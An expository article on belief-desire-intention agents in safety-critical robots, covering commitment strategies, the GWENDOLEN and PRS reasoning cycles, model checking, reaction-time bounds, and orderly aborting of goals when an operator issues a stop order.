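# Belief-desire-intention agents in control of safety-critical robots

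## How a belief-desire-intention agent chooses a robot's actions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using three explicit stores of data. Its beliefs are the statements it treats as true, its desires (or goals) are the outcomes it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it is carrying out. The terms come from philosophy, but the stores are ordinary data structures that an engineer can log and inspect. Programmers have built BDI agents to diagnose faults on the space shuttle, sequence aircraft arriving at Sydney airport, and make high-level decisions for robots, satellites and cars.

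Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe two circumstances in which a machine has to decide for itself. The first is when no human can control it directly, as in deep-sea exploration or the clean-up of a contaminated site. The second is when events move too fast for a human, as when unmanned aircraft must avoid each other. These machines can do harm, and after an accident or a near miss an investigator will want to know why the machine acted as it did. If a BDI agent made the decisions, the investigator can read the beliefs and goals behind each choice. However, somebody has to write the agent's plans, and in most implementations these are fixed in advance, as Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a review of attempts to loosen that restriction.

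### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman supplied the underlying idea in the 1980s. On his account, an intention is a commitment that changes how a person thinks from then on, which makes it more than a strong desire. A reviewer of his later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* writes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that an adopted plan should govern later behaviour unless there is a special reason to give it up.

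Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that an agent needs plans because thinking takes time and the world changes meanwhile. Research on automated planning had mostly assumed that the world would stay still while the planner worked. Decision theory took the list of options as given and ignored the time and computation needed to find the best one. These assumptions don't hold for a real agent, human or robot. Bratman, Israel and Pollack propose that an agent use its existing plans to limit what it has to think about. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting at a fixed hour can stop asking whether to go, work out how to get there, and dismiss any option that would make her miss it.

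For this to work, plans must be fairly stable, since an agent that constantly reviews its plans saves no effort. Plans should also be partial, so that someone can decide to buy a book and choose later whether to pay by cash or card. In Bratman and colleagues' architecture, a quick compatibility test screens out options that conflict with current plans, and a parallel mechanism readmits conflicting options that meet conditions the designer has listed in advance. They admit that the tuning is delicate. An agent gains nothing from its plans if it reopens them at every surprise, but it will miss changes that matter if it hardly ever reopens them. Engineers had to settle that balance as soon as they put such an agent on a robot, using the Procedural Reasoning System.

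Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, turned the philosophy first into a logic and then into a software design. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the problem in programming terms, using the example of an air traffic control system. The wind may shift while the system is computing a landing sequence or carrying one out. Classical decision theory calls for a new calculation after every change, while a conventional program runs to the end regardless. Both are bad policies at an airport, so the system needs to store its current choice, called an intention, and have a rule for when to reconsider it.

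Rao and Georgeff's abstract program is a loop. It generates options from a queue of events, selects some, adds them to the agent's intentions, executes a step, collects new events, and then drops goals it has achieved or found impossible. The loop is unusable as written because it requires logical proofs that may take unlimited time, so Rao and Georgeff simplified it. They restricted beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements, and used plans written in advance, so that the agent chooses what to do by looking up a plan. They also report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day. That is the developers' own figure for one system, but it fits the way plan libraries grow, since developers can add new plans without rewriting the old ones.

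### Where the agent sits in a robot

A BDI agent leaves steering to the robot's low-level feedback controllers, which measure a quantity such as wheel speed or heading, compare it with the desired value, and correct the difference many times a second. These controllers adjust smoothly but handle abrupt changes of course poorly. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a ruptured fuel line. Adjusting the existing settings cannot bring another line into use, so someone or something must notice the rupture and switch valves.

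The agent makes the high-level decisions but doesn't process camera images or set motor voltages. Software between the agent and the robot's hardware translates in both directions. It reduces streams of sensor readings to percepts, which are short symbolic facts such as "too close" or "at waypoint 1". It also passes the agent's commands, such as "move to waypoint 2", to the navigation and path-planning programs, which work out the trajectory and drive the motors.

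Engineers have built some systems as one large mathematical model in which each mode of operation has its own control equations. Dennis and colleagues object that the decision logic then becomes hard to read, reuse and check as it grows. Separating the layers keeps the decisions in one place. It also makes safety depend on the accuracy of the agent's percepts, since an agent can reason correctly from a wrong percept and still choose an unsafe action.

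### The reasoning cycle

BDI programming languages differ in detail but share a common core. This section uses GWENDOLEN because Louise Dennis and her collaborators designed it so that its programs can be checked automatically, and because *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines its behaviour exactly. A GWENDOLEN program consists mainly of plan rules, each with a triggering event, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals), and a body that lists the steps to take. An intention is a stack of such steps, each labelled with the event that put it there.

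The agent runs a loop, the reasoning cycle, and one pass goes as follows.

1. The agent collects new percepts and messages from the layer below.
2. It updates its beliefs. Each gain or loss of a belief counts as an event, as does the adoption of a goal.
3. It picks one intention to work on, passing over any that are suspended. If all of them are suspended, the agent sleeps.
4. It looks at the top of that stack. If a step is waiting there, no planning is needed. If there is only an event with no plan yet, the agent searches its rules for those whose trigger matches.
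5. It tests the guards of the matching rules against its current beliefs and goals. By default, the first rule in the program's order that passes is the one it uses.
6. It extends the intention by putting the body of the chosen rule on the stack in place of the unplanned event.
7. It runs the top step and no more. The step may be a physical action, a change of belief, a message or a new subgoal.

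GWENDOLEN numbers perception as its last stage, but the stages repeat in a loop, so the numbering only determines which stage is listed first. Because the agent runs one step of a plan per pass, new percepts can enter between any two steps, even during a long plan. However, under steps 4 and 5 of the loop, the agent tests a rule's guard when it adopts the rule and does not test it again while the plan's remaining steps run. If the guard's condition stops holding partway through, the plan continues unless the programmer has provided for that.

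Goals come in several types, which differ in what ends them. An achievement goal is a state of the world to bring about, such as being at waypoint 2. If the agent already believes the state holds, it does nothing. Otherwise it adopts a plan and keeps the step that posted the goal underneath it on the stack, so if the plan finishes and the agent still lacks the belief, it plans again. A perform goal is something to do, such as sweeping a camera across a room. The agent does it once and does not test the result. A maintenance goal is a condition to keep true over time, such as having enough battery charge to get home. GWENDOLEN has only achievement and perform goals, so its programmers must imitate maintenance goals with rules triggered by a belief such as "battery low".

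### A patrol, worked by hand

In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues use the example of a robot that patrols four waypoints, numbered 0 to 3, perhaps to inspect equipment at each. Four plan rules are enough to control the patrol.

| Triggering event | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: be at 1 | Believes it is at 0 | Drive from 0 to 1; adopt the goal of being at 2 |
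| New goal: be at 2 | Believes it is at 1 | Drive from 1 to 2; adopt the goal of being at 3 |
| New goal: be at 3 | Believes it is at 2 | Drive from 2 to 3; adopt the goal of being at 0 |
| New goal: be at 0 | Believes it is at 3 | Drive from 3 to 0; adopt the goal of being at 1 |

In GWENDOLEN's notation, the top row is `+!at(1) : {B at(0)} <- move(0, 1), +!at(2)`. The `!` marks a goal, the `+` means the agent adopts it, and `B` marks a belief.

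Suppose the robot is at waypoint 0 and the goal of being at waypoint 1 has just gone on the stack without a plan. In the first pass, the agent selects this intention, the only one it has. It finds one rule with a matching trigger, and the guard passes because the agent believes "at 0". The agent then puts the rule's body on the stack, which is to drive from 0 to 1 and then adopt the goal of being at 2. It runs the top step, sending the command `move(0, 1)` to the navigation software, and the robot drives. When the robot arrives, perception replaces the belief "at 0" with "at 1".

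In the second pass a step is already waiting on top of the stack, so the agent looks up no rules. The step is to adopt the goal of being at 2. The agent checks whether it already believes it is there, finds that it does not, and places the new goal on the stack with no plan yet. The wheels do not turn at all during this pass. In the next one the rule for waypoint 2 matches, its guard "at 1" passes, and the robot sets off again. After four drives it is back at 0 with the goal of being at 1, and the patrol repeats for as long as nothing goes wrong. (On Dennis's definition the stack grows by one entry at every waypoint, because the steps underneath never finish. A toy example can afford this.)

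If the corridor between 0 and 1 is blocked, the agent still issues `move(0, 1)`. The navigation software reroutes the robot because of the obstacle and, in one version that Stringer and colleagues describe, the robot ends up at waypoint 3. Perception reports "at 3", but the next step on the stack is still to adopt the goal of being at 2, so the agent adopts it. The only rule triggered by that goal has a guard that requires the belief "at 1", so the guard fails. There is a rule for waypoint 3, but it is triggered by the goal of being at 0, which is not currently on top of the agent's stack, so no rule applies.

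GWENDOLEN then raises a special event that marks the goal as one it cannot plan for. The programmer may have written a rule for that event too. Dennis suggests suspending the intention until the agent's beliefs change and some rule becomes usable. The robot would then wait at waypoint 3 with its goal intact. In a worse version of the blockage, the navigation software gives up and returns the robot to waypoint 0. The agent does not try again, even though it has a rule for reaching waypoint 1 from 0, because the plan has moved on and the goal on top of the stack is waypoint 2. If the body of the first rule had contained only the drive, the unmet goal of being at waypoint 1 would have returned to the top of the stack, and the robot would have driven at the obstruction repeatedly.

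If the agent acquires a new belief rather than a new goal and has no applicable rule for it, the agent drops the event and continues. This default is reasonable because most percepts need no response, but if the programmer forgot to write a rule for "too close", the agent will store that belief and keep driving.

The obvious fix for the blocked corridor is another rule telling the robot how to reach waypoint 2 from waypoint 3, but someone has to foresee the need for it. Stringer and colleagues built an extension that lets the agent write the repair itself. The agent keeps a description of what each action should do and a log of what it did. Once recent failures of an action reach a set threshold, the agent revises the description to match the log and uses a planning program to find an alternative. In the example, the planner returns `move(0, 1)`, which now leads to waypoint 3, followed by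 `move(3, 1)`. Stringer and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated patrols of five waypoints, with ten runs per setting. When each extra route had only a 10 per cent chance of being available, the agent repaired its plan in three of the ten runs; at 50 per cent or more, it succeeded in nine or ten. Because the repaired rule is new code, properties proved for the old program may not hold for the repaired one. Stringer and colleagues concede that re-checking may be too slow when a patch is needed quickly.

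### When an agent gives up a goal

A robot that waits forever has failed to give up, and so has one that keeps ramming the same obstacle. Rao and Georgeff had addressed when an agent should give up in their earlier work on logic, using definitions based on temporal logic, which deals with statements about time. Two of its operators recur throughout the literature on these agents. "Always", written □, means that something holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually", written ◇, means that it holds at some moment, with no deadline, so a robot that reaches waypoint 2 in ten years satisfies "eventually at 2". Engineers use "always" for safety requirements (always, no collision) and "eventually" for progress. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) represent the open future as a branching tree. They call a statement "inevitable" if it is true on every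 branch and "optional" if it is true on at least one. For example, it may be optional that John eventually visits London, while it is inevitable that one plus one always makes two.

They then define three strategies of commitment. Take an agent that intends a state φ to come about. Under blind commitment it keeps the intention until it believes φ holds:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) *until* BEL(φ) ]

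The other two strategies each add an alternative condition after "until" for dropping the intention. In single-minded commitment, the condition is that the agent no longer believes φ is possible, ¬BEL(optional ◇φ). In open-minded commitment, it is that φ is no longer among the agent's goals, ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ). These differences affect how a robot sent to waypoint 1 behaves.

| Strategy | Gives up the intention when | Corridor closed for good, and the agent knows it | Operator withdraws the goal |
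|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes the goal achieved | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes the goal achieved, or no longer believes it possible | Gives up | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | It believes the goal achieved, or no longer has it as a goal | Gives up | Gives up |

The open-minded agent gives up in the closed corridor because Rao and Georgeff do not allow an agent to hold a goal it believes it cannot achieve. An agent can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff single out one that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. It changes its goals when it has reason to but does not keep reconsidering its route.

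In the Sydney air traffic system, which was on trial with live radar data in 1995, the agent that sequenced the landings was single-minded. It kept its sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A change of wind alone did not make it recalculate. This strategy saves a great deal of computing and suits a schedule, but it would be less suitable for a robot arm near a person. An order to stop the arm is a change of goals, and only the open-minded strategy guarantees that the agent drops an intention when it drops the goal. The definition of that strategy requires only that the intention end, so whether the arm first puts down what it is holding depends on how the agent's programming language aborts or suspends a goal.

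By default, GWENDOLEN's achievement goals come close to blind commitment. The agent replans until it believes it has achieved the goal, unless the programmer has written a step that drops the goal. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded, provided it does not defer its intentions forever. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, which they grant is often hard for a real agent to satisfy. If a faulty position sensor reports "at 1", the agent will end the intention even if the robot is somewhere else.

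### Checking every run

Model checking covers every possible run of a system, while testing covers only the runs somebody tried. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and checks every sequence of states the system can pass through against a property written in temporal logic. If a run violates the property, the checker can report it as a counterexample. The description is usually a simplified model that an engineer has written by hand, so it may not match the real code. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the executions of the actual program, but Dennis and colleagues warn that it is typically much slower. AJPF, the tool that does this for GWENDOLEN agents, extends Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs (Dennis, 2024, *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*).

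No checker can run through everything the physical world might do, so Dennis and colleagues check the agent alone, feeding it every combination of percepts it could receive, whether or not the world would ever produce them. As a result, they can prove that the agent always believes nothing bad happens, but not that nothing bad ever happens. The guarantee covers the agent's choices, given its information. Other methods have to establish that the information is accurate and that the motors do what the agent commands.

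The patrolling robot example is small enough to check by hand. For this check, the position reported after any drive can be any of the four waypoints. One desirable property is that the agent always believes it is at waypoint 1 when it issues the command to drive from 1 to 2. This holds on every run, because the agent tests the guard and issues the command in the same pass, with no perception in between. A second desirable property is that the agent eventually believes it is at waypoint 2. This fails when the corridor is blocked, because the first drive ends at waypoint 3, no rule applies, and nothing further happens. The second property can be proved by assuming that every drive ends where it should, but the proof then applies to the robot only if that assumption holds.

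## The Procedural Reasoning System: keeping to a plan while reacting to events

SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) in the 1980s. Most planning programs then worked out a complete plan before the machine moved. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, argue that much of the information a plan needs becomes available only once the machine is acting. Someone driving to the airport, for example, finds out on the road which lane to take and when to slow down. A program that fixes every detail in advance can't use such information, and it may be unable to switch to a more urgent goal.

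PRS therefore plans only as far ahead as it needs to. It has the usual BDI stores and plan rules, and its developers called the rules "knowledge areas". The body of a plan rule is mostly a series of subgoals, and the agent chooses how to achieve each one when it gets there. A new belief, such as "obstacle ahead", can start a rule whatever the agent is doing.

### A real robot and a simulated Shuttle

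Georgeff and Lansky used PRS to control Flakey, SRI's mobile robot, in the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. In their scenario, an astronaut asks for a wrench, and the robot plans a route and goes to get it. If it detects on the way that one of the station's jets has failed, it interrupts the errand, deals with the jet, and then goes back for the wrench.

Flakey planned a path to a target room, found its way out of the room it was in, and physically drove through hallways, intersections and corners. It avoided obstacles and stopped when something blocked its path completely. A person simulated the jet failure by entering it at a keyboard. Flakey then interrupted its work and ran through a diagnosis that followed NASA's actual Shuttle procedures. Georgeff and Lansky give no success rate or timings, and the demonstration assumed a benign environment and a complete, accurate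 map. It is good evidence that one program could run errands and respond to emergencies, but it gives little indication of how reliably the program would do so in a busy building.

Flakey's agent also did work that later designs assign to a lower layer. Some of its plan rules read the sonars, counted doorways and kept the robot aligned with the walls. Other rules handled obstacle avoidance and could make the robot veer while it was still following its route. Because the agent handled obstacle avoidance itself, a slow reasoning cycle could cause a collision.

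The Shuttle work was larger. It covered the reaction control system, which consists of the small jets that turn the spacecraft and their helium-pressurised tanks of fuel and oxidiser. At least four mission controllers monitored this system continuously during a normal flight. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand wrote NASA's malfunction procedures as plan rules, much as they appeared in the manuals, and built a simulator to test them. They used two copies of PRS. One, called here the diagnosis agent, held the high-level procedures, and the other, the interface agent, handled sensors, switches and valves. Every valve operation involved a person, because the interface agent prompted an astronaut to move the switch and then waited for the indicator to confirm it.

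In simulation, the system detected and recovered from most of the possible malfunctions, including leaks, bad sensors and failed jets. Georgeff and Ingrand concede that critical research problems had to be solved before anyone could rely on it in space. By 1990 it was being tested at NASA's Johnson Space Center. *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* (Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao, 1992) adds a surveillance aircraft and a telecommunications network to the list of applications.

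### Several intentions at once

Even closing one valve takes more than one intention. After the astronaut moves the switch, the valve takes about two seconds to follow. Until it does, the indicator does not match the switch, and it also passes through a striped "barberpole" position. Either sign could mean a fault, so each triggers its own plan rule. The interface agent then has three intentions: to answer the request, to check the mismatch, and to check the barberpole. Both checks suspend themselves immediately. The barberpole check resumes when the switch and indicator match or after ten seconds, and it warns the astronaut only if the stripes are still there.

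The order in which an agent runs its intentions can affect whether it reports the right information. Suppose one of two pressure sensors on the oxidiser tank jams at 170 pounds per square inch (psi) while the other shows the normal 245. An alarm goes off, and the diagnosis agent requests the pressure to check whether the alarm is genuine. The interface agent has also detected that its sensors disagree. If it answers the request first, it will average the two readings and wrongly report 207 psi. Georgeff and Ingrand avoid this by labelling some plan rules "safety handlers" and running those first. The interface agent then waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, rejects the reading outside normal limits, and reports 245, so the diagnosis agent dismisses the alarm.

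This procedure, which astronauts also used, would reject the good sensor if the pressure really had fallen to 170 and the other sensor had jammed at 245. Running the safety check first would not help, because the check itself would give the wrong result.

PRS uses metalevel rules to decide the order. These have the same form as ordinary plan rules but concern the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. In *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, Ingrand and Georgeff (1990) describe how the interpreter invokes them.

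1. The interpreter finds every plan rule that applies to the latest events and records the list as a new belief.
2. That belief may itself trigger metalevel rules. If so, a list of those rules replaces the first list, and the interpreter looks again.
3. When it finds no further rules, it picks one at random from the last list and makes it an intention.
4. It runs one step of an intention that is ready to go, takes in new events, and starts over.

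If two ordinary rules apply and there is no metalevel rule for choosing between them, PRS picks one at random, whereas GWENDOLEN takes the first applicable rule in the program's order. If a metalevel rule does apply, PRS makes it the intention instead, and its steps can adopt several of the ordinary rules and order them. In the Shuttle system, a metalevel rule put the safety handlers first. Metalevel rules can trigger further metalevel rules, so a designer can add as much deliberation as the application needs.

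### Keeping to a plan, and giving up

By default, PRS keeps to the plan it has chosen for a goal. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, describe an agent that has chosen to achieve a goal through three subgoals in order. While it works out how to achieve them, it does not consider other ways to reach the main goal, even if a better one has appeared. This saves time, and Georgeff and Ingrand argue that the reasons for choosing a plan remain valid more often than not.

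PRS drops a goal when it believes that the goal is achieved or that it can't readily achieve it, which is close to single-minded commitment. Proving that a goal is impossible usually takes more knowledge than a robot has, so PRS uses a cruder test. It tries each applicable plan rule once with each set of particulars that fits, and gives up when all of these attempts have failed. A patrolling robot under this policy would not keep driving at the same obstruction, but it might abandon a delivery because someone stood in the corridor for a minute, unless the designer had written a metalevel rule for trying again.

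### The bound on reaction time

An agent that handles emergencies has to notice them soon enough. Ingrand and Georgeff use just three quantities to argue that PRS always notices an event within a fixed time. Let *p* be the longest time any single action can take, *t* the longest time the interpreter needs to find the plan rules for one event, and *n* the largest number of events that can arrive in a second. Let Δ be the longest possible delay before PRS notices an event.

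In the worst case an event arrives just as the longest action begins, so the agent must first wait for time *p*. It must also process whatever else arrives during the delay, which is at most *n*Δ events at a cost of *t* each. This gives

Δ = *p* + *n*Δ*t*, and therefore Δ = *p* / (1 − *nt*), provided that *nt* is less than 1.

The proviso means that events must not arrive faster than the interpreter can match them with rules. In the Shuttle application, Ingrand and Georgeff found that a limit of one second per action was satisfactory. The table uses that limit and an invented matching time of 0.02 seconds per event.

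| Events per second | Share of time spent matching (*nt*) | Longest delay before the agent notices an event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.25 seconds |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 seconds |
| 45 | 0.9 | 10 seconds |
| 50 or more | 1 or more | No bound |

The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast, which is a problem in an emergency, when a fault is likely to set off many alarms together. A designer can shorten the delay by dividing actions into smaller pieces, since Δ is proportional to *p*. Limiting each action to a tenth of a second would cut every delay in the table to a tenth of its value. A command such as "drive to waypoint 2" must then return at once and let the motion continue in the background, because an agent that waited for the robot to arrive would notice nothing on the way.

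Several other assumptions are easy to miss. The interpreter must find applicable rules by simple pattern matching, because open-ended logical deduction would leave *t* with no upper limit. The rule library must be finite. The sensors and the software around them must deliver each event within a bounded time, which PRS can't ensure. The computer must also run the agent when its turn comes.

Ingrand and Georgeff encountered that last condition when they measured the Shuttle system on a Sun workstation. The test lasted about six minutes and covered a failed pressure sensor, a failed regulator and a leak. The agents typically noticed an event within a few sixtieths of a second, and always in under one second. Finding the applicable rules also never took more than a second. The longest waits occurred because the workstation's Lisp system made one copy of PRS wait while the other used the processor.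 These figures are for unoptimised code on a 1990 machine, so a modern processor should do much better. However, the maximum delays come from a single test, and a longer test might have found longer ones.

Ingrand and Georgeff distinguish reaction, which is noticing an event, from response, which is having done something about it, and they prove a general time bound only for reaction. Metalevel rules run one step at a time like any others, so the agent still notices new events while it deliberates, but the deliberation may go on indefinitely. They suggest that a designer can require every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time, or can write a scheduling rule that interrupts the others and acts on the best answer so far. Even then, a response may have to wait for physical conditions to change. When a regulator fails, for example, the Shuttle procedure does not hand the replacement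 valve to the onboard computers until the pressure falls below 300 psi, because the computers would otherwise shut it again.

### How often to reconsider

A bound on reaction time does not determine how much time an agent should spend rethinking what it is already doing. Georgeff and Ingrand note that PRS becomes cautious and spends longer on decisions if its metalevel rules trigger often, but becomes bold and acts quickly if they trigger rarely.

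In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff compared the two policies in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid built for such experiments. An agent moves around the grid and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear while it is thinking or moving. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available, to compare easy and hard grids.

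Bold agents did well when the grid changed slowly, because their plans usually stayed good and they wasted little time checking them. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they found out sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had opened. The grid keeps changing while an agent reconsiders its plan, so slow planning favours boldness. Kinny and Georgeff also found that performance depended on how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to work. Later experimenters replicated and extended the results.

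The trade-off should hold for a robot near people. A hospital corridor may be nearly static at night and crowded in the morning, and an agent that is equally bold at both times will be too cautious at night or too bold in the morning. The Tileworld's scoring does not carry over, though. An agent that misses a hole there loses some points, which it can make up at the next one, whereas a robot can't make up for hitting somebody by delivering more parcels. A policy with the best average score may therefore be unacceptable. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, treats the matter as one of principle and asks when an agent ought to undo a commitment, which can't be determined from a score alone.

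PRS partly solves this problem, since an agent can commit firmly to its route and still have rules that start as soon as a person comes too close. These rules run whether or not the agent chooses to reconsider its plan, but only if somebody has written them and the metalevel rules give them priority.

The same goes for an order to stop. Georgeff and Lansky explain that a message from outside enters the agent's database, and that the agent must then decide what to do about it, "if anything". The decision may depend on the type of message, the sender's reliability and the agent's current intentions. This is sensible for an assistant that fetches wrenches, but it means that the bound covers only how soon the agent notices a stop order. The plan rules determine whether and how soon the robot obeys, so a designer who wants a reliable stop must give it a rule that always takes priority over other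 rules and always finishes within a known time.

Rules for the Shuttle were also unusually easy to write, because NASA had already worked out what to do about each malfunction. Georgeff and Ingrand remark on how little planning the agent needed with such a rich set of procedures. Nobody has a comparable manual for operating a robot in corridors with people in them, so the robot's developers would have to write one.

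### From fast enough to provably on time

In a "hard" real-time system, such as one controlling an aircraft or a nuclear power plant, a missed deadline can be catastrophic. Musliner (1995) stresses that such a system has to be predictably fast enough, not just fast. PRS meets that standard for noticing events, if its assumptions hold, but the designer has to guarantee the timing of everything after that.

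SRI later built a lighter relative called PRS-Lite and used it extensively for complex tasks on a mobile robot. Other researchers have worked on how to choose which intention to run next, which PRS left to metalevel rules. John Thangarajah and colleagues proposed a method that requires no extra work from the programmer. Before the agent runs, the method estimates, for each subgoal, how much of the range of possible situations the agent's plans cover. The agent can then prioritize an intention that is at risk of having no usable plan, and advance it while one still applies.

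*Multiagent Intention Progression with Reward Machines* presents a scheduler for several agents that share an environment. It outperformed earlier schedulers in simulations where nobody had designed the agents to work together. This matters for a robot that shares a floor with another manufacturer's machines.

Better scheduling can help an agent achieve more of its goals, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that a particular action will finish on time. To prove that, an engineer must show that the worst-case times for every step from sensor to motor add up to less than the deadline. Researchers working on vehicle platoons have attempted such proofs with timed automata, which are models with explicit clocks.

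## Calling off a goal in progress: abort, suspend and resume

When a stop order reaches the agent, the robot may have a load in its gripper, a door open behind it and several plans under way. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded commitment would end the intention, but it does not specify what to do with the load or the door.

James Harland and John Thangarajah at RMIT University in Melbourne, with David Morley and Neil Yorke-Smith at SRI International, worked out a procedure for ending a task in progress in an orderly way. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) covers calling a goal off, *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) covers pausing it, and *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) combines the two. Their running example is a software office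 assistant rather than a robot. Alice asks it to help her submit a conference paper and later calls the submission off. The agent must then cancel the paper's registration number and withdraw a request it has sent to her manager.

### Failure leaves the goal standing

Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish failure from abort, although both end a plan. A failure means that the agent could not do something that is still needed, so it is reasonable to try again. An abort means that the goal is no longer needed, whether or not the agent could achieve it. A failure starts at the lowest step and passes up to the plan and perhaps the goal above it, while an abort starts at the withdrawn goal and passes down to everything serving it. Dropping a goal is cruder than aborting it, because the agent just stops work without cleaning up.

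Suppose a robot is carrying a drum of radioactive waste to a storage bay, and an operator presses a stop button that is wired only to the navigation software. That software halts the wheels and reports to the agent that its `move` action failed, which is the same report the agent would receive if a crate had fallen across the corridor. The agent still has the goal of getting the drum to the bay, so it looks for another plan, finds one that uses the east corridor, and sets off again. If the operator presses the button a second time, the agent will treat that as another blocked route.

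The same behaviour follows from the formal definition of a goal in CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), an abstract language for defining exactly how BDI agents execute. A CAN goal, written here as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), consists of a success condition *s*, a program *P* for achieving the goal, and a failure condition *f*. The agent handles the goal as follows.

- If the agent believes *s*, the goal ends in success.
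- If it believes *f*, the goal ends in failure.
- If it believes neither, it runs the next step of *P*.
- If *P* has finished or failed and the agent still believes neither, it starts *P* again from the beginning.

The agent also persists within *P*. When one plan rule for an event fails, the agent tries the next applicable one, and *P* itself fails and starts again only when none are left. In the drum example, *s* is "drum in bay" and *f* might be "no route exists". A failed `move` makes neither true, so a CAN agent keeps pursuing the goal.

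Adding "the operator has ordered a stop" to *f* ends the goal, but plain CAN then abandons *P* immediately, which amounts to a drop. The ending also counts as a failure. If the delivery was part of a larger plan to clear a contaminated room, that plan fails too, and the agent may choose another plan that moves the same drum. The operator therefore has to withdraw the highest goal that covers what she wants stopped, and the agent has to treat the order as a withdrawal.

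### The order of events in an abort

Thangarajah and colleagues allow each plan to have an abort-method, a set of clean-up steps. To abort a goal, the agent aborts the plan it is using for that goal, waits until no plan for that goal is active, and then drops the goal without trying another plan. To abort a plan, it does the following.

1. It aborts every subgoal that the plan started and that is still in progress.
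2. It waits until none of them is active.
3. It runs the plan's own clean-up steps.
4. It reports to the parent goal that the plan has failed.

If someone has aborted the parent goal as well, the report in step 4 has no further effect. Otherwise the agent may choose another plan for the parent goal. For example, an operator who says "not down that corridor" is aborting a plan, and the robot should look for another way, whereas "leave the drum" aborts the goal.

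The order to abort passes down the tree of goals and plans, and the clean-up runs from the bottom up. In the 2007 version, the agent gives each running plan an identifier *v* and tests two conditions.

should-abort(*v*) = the agent has marked *v*, or any plan or goal above *v*, for aborting

abort-now(*v*) = should-abort(*v*) **and** nothing below *v* is still active

A plan switches from its normal steps to its clean-up only when abort-now becomes true, which happens after everything beneath the plan has finished cleaning up. Harland and colleagues add a check before every normal step, so all normal work under the aborted goal stops as soon as the mark appears among the agent's beliefs.

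Programmers do not have to write any of this by hand, because a translator turns the original plan rules and their clean-up steps into a longer program of ordinary rules. Any language with such rules could therefore adopt the method. Harland and colleagues report that translation typically adds three goals and three plans for each original goal and its plan. For most robots this increases running time only modestly, but it gives a model checker considerably more to explore.

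### A waste drum, halfway down the corridor

Suppose the robot's delivery plan has four steps: reserve a storage bay, lift the drum, carry it to the bay while holding a shield door open, and set it down. Carrying the drum and holding the door are parallel subgoals, each with its own plan. The operator aborts the delivery when the robot is halfway down the corridor.

1. The agent marks the delivery goal for aborting, and all ordinary steps beneath it halt. The drive command that is already running continues to its end, because Harland and colleagues treat a single action as indivisible.
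2. The carrying plan has no active subgoals, so its clean-up can start. The robot drives to the nearest marked set-down spot, lowers the drum, opens its gripper and records the drum's location.
3. The door plan has no clean-up steps of its own, so it ends at once.
4. When both subgoals have gone, the delivery plan runs its clean-up, which closes the shield door and releases the bay.
5. The delivery plan reports failure to the delivery goal. The agent tries no other plan and drops the goal.

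The delivery plan's clean-up is a safer place to close the door than the door plan's, because it cannot start until the carrying plan's clean-up has finished. The procedure makes parent plans wait for their children but does not make siblings wait for each other, so if the door plan closed the door, it might do so while the robot was driving through with the drum. The delivery plan's clean-up should also release the bay, because the robot finished reserving it long ago and no active plan remains to undo the reservation. Alice's agent likewise cancels her paper number from the top plan.

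Clean-up steps have to suit the point the plan has reached. If the abort arrives before the robot has lifted the drum, there is nothing to lower. An abort-method can be a full program with its own goals and plans, so it can test for such cases, but the programmer has to think of them. Harland and colleagues describe clean-up as forward recovery, meaning that the agent continues from its current state to a stable one. The aim is not to undo what the robot has done, since some actions cannot be undone, and carrying the drum back to where it came from might be riskier than leaving it in the corridor.

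The table compares three ways in which the same order could take effect.

| | Order arrives as a failed `move` | Agent drops the goal | Agent aborts the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery goal | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Next movement | Sets off by another route | Finishes the current drive command | Finishes the current drive command, then goes to a set-down spot |
| Drum | In the gripper | In the gripper | On a marked spot, with its location on record |
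| Shield door | Open | Open | Closed |
| Storage bay | Reserved | Reserved | Free |

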